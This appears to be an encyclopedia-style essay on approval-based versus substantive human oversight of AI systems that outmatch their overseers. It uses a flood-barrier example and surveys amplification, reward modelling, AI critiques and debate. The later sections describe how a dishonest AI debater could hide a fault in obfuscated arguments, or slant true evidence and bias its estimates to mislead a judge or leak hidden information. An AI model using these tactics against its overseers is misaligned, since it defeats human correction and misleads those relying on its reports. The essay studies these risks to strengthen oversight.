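# Approval and substantive human oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers

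## What it means to approve and what it means to oversee

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of judging and directing what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in many fields now regard it as a critical safeguard, perhaps the last one. In familiar cases, such as a senior radiologist auditing an AI tool's readings of head scans, the overseer knows the work at least as well as the system does. As AI systems become more capable, more overseers are judging work they could not have produced. They may still be able to tell good work from bad, or they may only be able to approve or reject work they don't understand. Researchers disagree about which is true, and for what kinds of work.

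A hypothetical town on an estuary floods every few winters. An AI system has designed a flood barrier for it, with drawings, a hydraulic model and a cost estimate, and the town board must accept or reject the design at its next meeting. None of the board's seven members is an engineer. They can read the cost estimate, but they cannot tell whether the foundations will hold.

If the board can only accept or reject work, it exercises approval-based oversight. Substantive oversight requires that the overseer's judgement track the merits of the work, and that the overseer be able to change the work's content as well as block it. An overseer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

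### What an overseer can do

A vote is one of several powers that the town could give its board:

- setting the task, which includes deciding how severe a flood the barrier must withstand, and whether the town wants a barrier at all;
- proposing a design of its own, or one from another source;
- amending the system's design, for instance by moving the gates upstream;
- questioning the system and holding back its vote until it has answers;
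- accepting or rejecting the finished design;
- revoking the mandate, so that somebody else takes over the work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how users lose such powers as an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software tools) gains autonomy. The paper defines five roles for the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over any part of the job. A consultant can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may have no way to edit the output directly. An approver signs off on consequential actions and sees the plan only for information. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In the paper's running example, a user requests a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should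 achieve, but it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked.

These powers cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. An observer can shut the whole system down but cannot reject a single piece of its work. Requiring approval does not always change much either. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn revenue on its own carries similar risks to one that can do so after one simple approval. They also insist that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable system can still consult its user at every step. Designers can therefore give overseers as many powers as they like, but they cannot give them the expertise to judge the system's work in the same way.

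### Whether the judgement tracks quality

One way to test a board's judgement is to ask whether it would also have approved a bad design. Suppose the AI system had submitted a different barrier, whose plans would look the same to a lay reader but whose foundations would wash out in ten years. If the board would have approved that one too, it was rubber-stamping, even if the barrier it actually approved is sound.

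The test concerns rates of acceptance, so a single vote cannot settle it. Suppose one in ten designs that reach such boards is defective. If a board accepts 95 per cent of both the sound and the defective designs, one in ten of the barriers it accepts is still defective. If it accepts the same share of sound designs but only 20 per cent of defective ones, defects fall to about 2 per cent of what it accepts. A board that rejects everything approves no bad barriers, but its votes carry no information about quality either. An attentive board and an inattentive one can look alike from outside, since both produce minutes recording a vote in favour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore warns that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight.

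An overseer can have plenty of power and little judgement. For example, a board with the right to amend might shorten the foundations because they look expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest that when information is too complex for users to follow, their involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. AI companies provide a milder example. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, a category in which the human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of this, as the category defines it, without understanding the work.

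Conversely, a retired hydraulic engineer in the public gallery may see within minutes that the foundations are too shallow but have no vote. Or the members may have a vote that makes no difference because the contractor has already poured the concrete. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls choices that only seem to affect the system "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In a related arrangement, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues regard this arrangement as the most worrying one because it creates an illusion of human control.

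Power and judgement may still influence each other in the overseer's mind. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about feelings, so a binding vote might make the town board feel better informed about foundations without adding to what it knows.

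### Three capability gaps

The capability gap is the difference between what a system can do and what its overseer can do. It may be a gap in time, expertise or comprehension.

A time gap can undermine oversight even by people who know the work well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had the expertise and a sample solution, but only 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. Bodkin and colleagues argue that in AI research, the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI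 and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of those companies' new code.

The town board's main problem is a lack of expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent that acts faster than a person can review its work and one that operates outside the reviewer's field. Board members could in principle learn hydraulic engineering or hire someone who knows it.

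Teaching would not help with a comprehension gap. For example, the shape of the barrier might come from a model of the estuary's currents that predicts them very well but that no engineer alive can follow. AI research may already offer a partial example. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers must explain AI-assisted work to independent auditors, without AI help, and show that they thoroughly understand its design. The researchers would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry at large understands. Further research could close that gap, and it is hard to know in advance whether people can never understand a reason or just don't understand it yet.

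The kind of gap matters because the remedies differ. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed for the particular failure. Further review helps only with fallibility. Seven more shopkeepers on the town board would catch more arithmetic mistakes but no more errors in the foundations. More reviewers or careful sampling can narrow a time gap, while an expertise gap calls for training, advisers or good explanations. In practice, the gaps also overlap. A board that could learn enough in five years also has a time problem when winter is three months away.

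### Verdicts that train and verdicts that authorise

A yes or no can serve two purposes. An authorising verdict allows an action to go ahead, as when the board approves a barrier and construction begins. A training verdict is used to shape the system and doesn't authorise anyone to build anything. For example, before the AI system reached the town, the system's developer might have shown hundreds of people pairs of draft barriers, recorded which of the two they preferred, and adjusted the system towards designs of the kind they chose.

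Mistakes in authorisation and in training have different consequences. A wrong authorisation may leave the town with one bad barrier, which could be disastrous and impossible to undo. Scattered mistakes in training verdicts can partly cancel out, but a consistent one, such as a preference for designs with confident summaries, can teach the system to write confident summaries. An overseer may therefore be good enough for one of these jobs but not the other.

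Common terminology hides the difference. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who can override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Technical work on oversight divides along similar lines. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes its own method, which operates once the system is in use, from methods that change training to make a model easier to judge.

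### The conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they work out what a person needs to achieve it. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. Causal power is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world, which the board has if its vote binds the contractor. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation. Self-control is the ability to decide for any of the available courses of action and follow through, and a board may have too little of it if it takes up the barrier at midnight, after forty other agenda items. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, which a board member may lack if his or her brother supplies the concrete.

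On this account the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control amounts to moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An uncomfortable result follows for the town. If the members could not have known that the foundations were too shallow, they are not morally responsible for the collapse, although every one of them signed. (Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their account as a legal one.)

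Much depends on the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. They set aside the question of how much is enough. For the flood barrier, the main question is whether seven laypeople with a good summary know enough to vote. The focus on risk also makes their notion narrower than substantive oversight. A barrier might be safe but cut the fishing fleet off from its harbour. A board whose only task is to keep the town from harm could oversee such a design effectively and still have no part in deciding what the town wanted.

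### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux classify human involvement by its causal role in a decision. Involvement is constitutive, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. On an older scale of automation levels, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer acts at one level only if the human approves, and at the next level it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. These levels are one increment of automation apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind. In the town, if nobody turns up to the meeting, the barrier is not built if the meeting is a gate, but the work goes ahead if it is a switch.

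A compulsory sign-off is a gate, even when it has become routine. Baum and Laux conclude that it is not in itself oversight, a word they reserve for a corrective role that a person is prepared for and able to carry out. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is part of the machinery, and a well-prepared person at a switch may offer more protection. The point about clicking is persuasive, but the definition seems too strict. A board that studies a proposed barrier, finds its foundations weak and refuses permission is acting as a gate, and it is also doing what anyone would want an overseer to do. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve and oversee, though they warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself.

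Manheim and Homewood use the terms differently. They call measures that prevent failures before or during operation "control", and review after the fact or work at the level of policy "oversight". In their usage, the vote on the barrier is control, and an inspection after its first winter is oversight. In the wider sense, an overseer is whoever is responsible for judging and directing the system's work, whether by approving actions in advance or by being able to stop the system while it runs.

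People can have a corrective role without watching each decision. Baum and Laux include periodic review, which affects later decisions, and a role they call anticipatory, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does. The board might rule, for example, that no design may close the harbour and that every design must pass an independent load test. Baum and Laux think this role could remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Gaube and colleagues likewise spread oversight across several layers of an organisation, from the radiologist who corrects one report to the compliance officer who can order a hospital's system to be retrained.

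### Scalable oversight and the four positions

Scalable oversight is the research field that looks for ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI system, usually with help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022 the concern had widened from overseers' limited time to their limited ability, with Bowman and colleagues writing of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses the field's protocols in production, but less formal supervision by AI is spreading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, reports that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally,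 and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight.

There are four positions on what an outmatched overseer can do. Some researchers hold that people can oversee substantively with AI assistance, for example through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, or amplification, in which AI helpers break a hard question into pieces that a person can manage. Others think informed approval is enough. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, suggested that an AI system should have to teach a person the reasons for any consequential action, perhaps with a quiz, before taking it. Sceptics reply that approval loses its meaning as the capability gap widens, and Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless". The fourth position would give people authority over goals, rules and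 institutions. The people of the town would decide how much flooding they can live with, what tests a barrier must pass and who answers for it if it fails, and would leave its design to others.

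## The case that people can oversee substantively with AI assistance

Proponents of this view argue that a board of seven laypeople doesn't need to follow a barrier's hydraulic model to oversee substantively. AI assistants can break a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can make, and developers can train the assistants to bring up whatever would change the verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) expresses the hope that a well-played debate between two AI systems will yield "honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". Bowman and colleagues later framed this hope as a question that experiments with judges could test.

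Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for people to oversee. The easiest are tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph. Next are tasks that people cannot do but can recognise when done successfully, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. With harder tasks, people cannot recognise success unaided because the answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice, though they might recognise it if somebody pointed it out. The critic can also be wrong, so somebody may then have to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on.

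### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. Nobody can judge such a design well at a glance, and waiting ten years to see how each system turns out would yield very little training data. Iterated amplification instead builds the training signal from easier questions.

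Suppose the town wants an AI assistant that can compare two flood barriers. A person breaks the comparison into sub-questions, such as what each barrier would cost, which streets it would keep dry and what could go wrong with it. She gives each sub-question to a copy of the current assistant and combines the answers into a verdict. The developers then train the assistant to produce the same verdict on its own in one step. The improved assistant replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

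At first the assistant answers at random, so the person does all the work and the assistant learns to copy her simplest answers. She can then use the assistant's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the assistant learns to answer too. If all goes well, the final assistant approximates what an enormous team of copies of her would conclude. If each question is split into three sub-questions, ten rounds of splitting produce 59,049 questions at the lowest level.

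The person applies her values when she combines the answers, for instance when she decides how much trouble to accept for the fishing fleet in order to keep more cellars dry. Christiano and colleagues have no outside measure of a good answer, and the goal is implicit in how she combines the answers. To save her time, they train a second model to imitate how she divides questions and combines answers.

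This case depends on whether a person can coordinate several copies of an assistant to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is a modest requirement. Ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one still provide something to learn from, so the team can be very inefficient. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics, a problem the copies don't have.

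Christiano and colleagues tested five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The assistant learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, and they concede that the results do not show whether people can divide up real problems. The team was also slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the assistant was one level below, because each correct answer depended on several correct sub-answers.

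### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that a user judge results instead of assembling answers. In ordinary reward modelling, the user gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a separate model learns to predict the user's judgements, and the agent trains to earn high predicted scores. This works only for results the user can judge. In the recursive version, developers first train an agent on a task the user can judge unaided. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

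Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. For the barrier, one assistant might summarise how the design fared in fifty simulated storms, and another might compare the cost estimate with those of similar projects.

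The method assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". How widely this holds is disputed, and Leike and colleagues themselves name an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is no easier than giving it. A board that cannot work out whether the foundations will hold cannot tell whether an AI system's "yes" is right. Leike and colleagues propose requiring an explanation along with the answer, because they expect explanations to be easier to check than to write.

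The user also has to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant looks at what the barrier does to the silt in the harbour, training may push that aspect of the design in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a division and another could look for gaps in it. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to bigger mistakes in the next. They argue that if developers can keep these errors bounded, the user can extend her trust from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the work and leaves more of the detail to systems she has come to trust, so her judgement of the last agent is only as good as the weakest assistant below it.

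### AI-written critiques

Having one model point out the faults in another's work is simpler than these hierarchies, and researchers at OpenAI have tried it with human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models both to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. One of the passages is a villager's account of a quiet king called Steve. A summary that sets the story in a medieval kingdom sounds right, but a good critique points out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

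People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and assisted readers found the planted flaws 50 per cent more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they were also generally better at criticising their own work. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, because the assistance has to improve as the systems being judged improve.

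Saunders and colleagues also found a less encouraging result when they compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what the flaw was. They saw no clear sign that the second ability catches up with the first as models grow, and infer that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. The town's assistant might rate the barrier as defective but comment only on the colour of the railings.

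Most of the passages were shorter than 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words. The readers could have found the flaws alone with more time and care, so the experiment shows that critiques help readers who lack time or attention, but not that they would help readers who lack expertise, such as a shopkeeper judging a building's foundations.

### Debate

A critique may be wrong or misleading, and the board may be unable to tell. Irving and colleagues therefore let the other side reply. In their game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Developers would train the two by having them play each other many times, as they have done with systems that play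 Go.

In a debate about the barrier, Alice might first claim that the foundations reach firm clay. Bob replies that at pier four they stop two metres short. Alice cites a borehole that struck clay higher up, and Bob points out that it is 200 metres from pier four. The board can check the distance on a map. A full case for or against the barrier would branch into thousands of arguments and replies. The debate follows only one line through them, and the board takes the result as evidence about the rest because both sides had every reason to choose their strongest line.

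Irving and colleagues base the debate method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an honest opponent needs to refute only one part. Irving and colleagues therefore want one successful refutation to decide the debate, even if the loser made several good points. They emphasise that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

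*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks small enough to solve. Both start with a question the overseer cannot answer and lead to one they can. Debate also resembles amplification because it mainly serves to produce verdicts for training. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the system's opening answer. Amplification likewise discards the tree of sub-questions, and the finished assistant may reach its answers in a different way. A board deciding whether to authorise a single barrier would therefore benefit from the arguments only if someone held the debate in front of it.

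### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with little computing power asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. The protocol is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover.

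Three classes of problem matter for debate:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It may take extremely long to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.
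- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A machine with *n* bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ different states without repeating one, so these computations can be exponentially long.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems it can settle. The judge can settle problems in P alone, and problems in NP if one AI system may give it evidence. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, the question becomes whether Alice can make a statement that leads the judge to side with her whatever Bob replies. In symbols this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *x* and *y* are the two statements and *H* is the judge's verdict. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". They prove that with polynomially many turns and optimal play, such a judge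 can decide any question in PSPACE.

Two debaters can repeatedly halve a disagreement about a long computation until a judge can settle it. Suppose Alice claims that a machine will print "yes" after 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. The judge cannot run the machine for that long, so Alice also states what is in its memory at the halfway point. If her claim about the end is false, she must be wrong about at least one half. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states what is in the memory at the middle of that half, and they continue. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice has told the truth throughout, Bob has no false half to pick and loses.

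The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an exponentially long computation takes polynomially many rounds. Because the memory is small, each of Alice's statements is also short enough for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice gives the total for each half, Bob disputes one, and they repeat this within the disputed half until a single number is left. The judge only has to do some additions and test that number.

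Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, since a town board is not an algorithm. A person may reject a sound argument because its conclusion conflicts with their beliefs. Some questions require weighing many lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows one. Others involve concepts that the judge doesn't have, although this may matter less than it seems. If both debaters accept that certain mathematical objects are unique, a judge who has never heard of them may still see that something built only from them must be unique too. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy and don't claim to know whether people can judge such steps reliably.

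The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems lack. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even with limited computing time. In one protocol, the question concerns a long computation that sometimes calls for a human judgement. One debater estimates at each step how likely the next result is to be a one rather than a zero, and the other accepts the estimate or objects. If there is an objection, the verifier tests only the disputed step, which may mean asking people for repeated judgements.

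### What an honest critic saves

A critic helps more when faults are rarer. Suppose the plans for the barrier must meet 1,000 requirements but violate one, and the board can check any requirement in an hour. If the board checks requirements at random without repeating any, *n* checks find the fault with probability *n*/1,000, so the board needs 950 hours to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. If an honest critic points to the fault, the board needs one hour to confirm it.

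If 100 of the requirements are violated, the board hardly needs a critic. Each random check has about a one in ten chance of finding a fault, so the chance of finding none in 29 checks is about 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. But a very capable system is more likely to produce a design with only one or two faults. A critic helps most with such a design, because unaided checks are least likely to find the faults.

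A critic that invents a fault wastes an hour, since the board can look up the requirement and see that the design meets it, but if the critic misses a real fault, the town may lose its barrier. Suppose one in ten designs contains a fault, and the critic reports nine in ten of those faults and invents none. If it reports nothing, the chance that the design is faulty falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if the critic shares the designer's blind spots, or its training didn't reward reporting faults, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Debate is an attempt to supply that reward by having the critic win when it finds a fault.

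### When the checker makes mistakes

In the example, the board checks each requirement perfectly, which real boards don't. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes the case where the person may err and a single, possibly dishonest AI system supplies the arguments.

In one protocol, a language model makes a fixed claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The conference organiser asks for a detail and checks the model's answer against records that the model cannot change. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each passed check adds to the evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it. She may also ask for clarification, but the answers use up rounds and don't count as evidence.

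Passing a check is evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing, whatever the model replies. The organiser can ensure this by listing every requirement in advance, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once, and picking one at random to check in each round. If there are *J* requirements and at least one is violated, she has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking a violated one. She can use some rounds to check entries that look suspicious, as long as every round has a fixed chance of being a random draw.

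Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a bungled check always passes. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent, the organiser accepts only when the evidence reaches 20. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets at fair or unfavourable odds has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty. The 5 per cent limit holds whatever strategy the model uses, even if it adapts its answers to her questions.

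A true claim can be rejected if, in any round, the model fails to give an adequate answer or the person fails to check it correctly. If the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the person 98 per cent, a true claim has at least about a 97 per cent chance of surviving one round, but the guaranteed chance of surviving ten rounds is only about 74 per cent. More rounds therefore reduce the risk of accepting false claims but increase the risk of rejecting true ones. In one numerical example, Zhang and colleagues set limits of 10 per cent for false acceptances and 20 per cent for false rejections, and their formulas guarantee both limits for reviews of two to eleven rounds.

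For other tasks, no number of rounds works. If there are 100 requirements, a single conflict and a person who checks correctly 90 per cent of the time, the organiser would need more than 300 passes in a row to bring the false acceptance rate down to 5 per cent. Twenty rounds would be far too few, but over 300 rounds a sound schedule would have almost no guarantee of passing. Without a critic to point out the conflict, she has the same problem as the board with its 950 hours.

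Several small checks can still be more reliable than one full check. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who must verify the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). She could multiply them herself, which would expose any error if she made no slips. They assume that she manages this about 94 per cent of the time, so she could accept a wrong product up to 6 per cent of the time. With the same total effort, she could instead run five short randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. She would then accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. Of the two methods, only the short tests meet targets of at most 5 per cent false acceptances and 10 per cent false rejections.

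The advantage depends on how much easier the small checks are. Each check gets only a fifth of the effort, and a true claim has to pass all five. When Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load of the full multiplication, the full multiplication also meets both targets. These loads are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in people.

No people took part in their simulations either. A smaller Claude model questioned a larger one about difficult science problems, and accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers without revision but only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On a harder set of questions, the same verifier accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. A pair of stronger models still favoured correct answers on the harder set. The verifiers ran none of the prescribed checks, so the theorems don't cover them. Plausible questions and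 answers alone were apparently not enough once the material was too hard for the verifier.

For the flood barrier, the protocol would work for any requirement that a layperson can check against a fixed record, such as whether every wall in the drawings is as thick as the building code requires. Before a layperson could use it to check whether the barrier will survive a storm, an engineer would have to turn that question into a complete list of things to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal version of a claim does not show that the formal version captures the original.

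### Obfuscated arguments

An honest critic can save the board 949 hours if it knows where the fault is, but a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument in which nobody, including the critic, knows where the fault is.

In recursive debate, Alice divides a claim into smaller ones and Bob chooses which to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that Alice may find a division in which exactly one of the smaller claims is false, but neither she nor Bob can feasibly work out which. They credit Barnes (2020) with an example from primality testing. Suppose Alice asserts that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't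 prime, using tests that don't require finding a factor. But to identify the false claim he would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for numbers this large. If he guesses, he has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and losing to Alice.

Bob is now checking at random. In this example the judge could also run the fast test, but most arguments have no such test. A design may rest on thousands of linked calculations that lead to a suspicious result, yet no expert or AI system can find the mistake.

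In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then tries to win by picking a part for which his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If one of her 1,000 claims is false and she cannot tell which, Bob can safely give each a probability of 99.9 per cent, because she does not know which estimate to challenge. His estimates still add up to one expected false claim, which is enough to cast doubt on her conclusion. The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which here means that no feasible computation can tell the real pattern of true and false claims from a random one with the same odds.

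This reply holds only under certain conditions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarises the result as showing that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, under stability assumptions. Roughly, this means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny errors in the estimates. This condition can be demanding. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent claims to hold, lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to about 37 per cent. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence is much less sensitive to such errors. As in every kind of debate, the debaters must also have learned to play well.

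Even if the method succeeds, a board may learn that a design probably contains a mistake without learning where. Its verdict would then reflect the quality of the design, but the board could do little except reject the design or send it back, because it wouldn't know what to change.

### True evidence with a slant

Even when a debate leads to the right verdict through true statements, the winner may shape what the judge believes about other things. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of true evidence could establish that it is, and a debater with another aim can pick the set that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge correctly finds the bridge unsafe, but may also come to blame the maintenance crew.

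Holland and colleagues study a debate protocol in which one debater estimates the result of every step and the other may object. The estimates can never be exact, so the second debater has to tolerate small differences. The first debater can use this tolerance to raise every estimate slightly if some hidden hypothesis is true and lower every estimate slightly if it is false. No single change is big enough to justify an objection, but together the changes shift the record of the debate in one direction. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough changes barely affect the first debater's chance of winning. Yet the information in the record about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the change, until the record reveals about as much as there is to know about the hypothesis.

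With the constants in their theorem, the debater can safely shift each estimate by at most about 0.04 percentage points, so it would take millions of steps for much information to build up. That is a long debate for people but not necessarily for AI systems. A debater may also reveal information without adjusting anything. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for any marked entry and always returns a correct one, but the half of the list it comes from still reveals where most of the marks are.

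Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets the cross-examiner object to a persistent bias over many rounds even if no single estimate is far enough off to challenge. Under this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater with a detectable persistent bias wins less than 1 per cent of the time. The verifier has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of passing information.

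Their theorems measure how much a record reveals but not how far it misleads, so they do not show whether a judge would notice the record's slant or draw a false conclusion from it. For the psychological half of the argument, they cite Hu and colleagues (2026), in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims. The objection is still serious for a board that has to vote again next month. The board might be right about the barrier and then dismiss a maintenance contractor who had done nothing wrong, because of how the winning side presented the evidence.

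Irving and colleagues had already proposed that judges should punish misleading behaviour when the opponent exposes it, even if doing so leaves the original question unanswered. That would help if the opponent noticed the slant and had a reason to mention it. In the bridge debate, an opponent arguing that the bridge is safe might well attack the evidence of neglect. But if both systems agree that the bridge is unsafe, or share an interest in blaming the crew, neither has a reason to mention the slant.

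## The case that informed approval is enough

Debate and amplification aim to let people judge the content of work they could not have produced. A less demanding view holds that people keep enough control if an AI system does nothing important without their consent and they understand what they are consenting to. On this view, the town board's members must know what the barrier will do for the town, what it will cost and what could go wrong, and they must be free to refuse. The case for informed approval starts from an old argument that people can judge things they could not make themselves, as voters in a democracy judge laws that few of them could draft.

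### The guest and the cook

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. He considers the objection that only a physician can tell whether another physician has treated a patient well, so only people skilled in government should judge those who govern. He replies in part that a crowd can pool its knowledge, since different members understand different parts of a thing. He adds that the user of a thing sometimes judges it better than its maker, as the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than a carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

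Pooling does little for the town board, because no member understands foundations. Aristotle also doubted that it worked for every group. The comparison with the guest is more useful, because the residents know which streets flood first, when the fishing boats have to leave and how much they would mind a concrete wall in front of the sea. An AI system may know none of this unless they tell it.

In *Pericles' Funeral Oration*, Thucydides has the Athenian statesman Pericles say that the citizens are "able to judge at all events if we cannot originate". This is Crawley's translation, and another mentions only deciding policy or submitting it to discussion. In both, Pericles wants discussion before action, so he means more than just voting.

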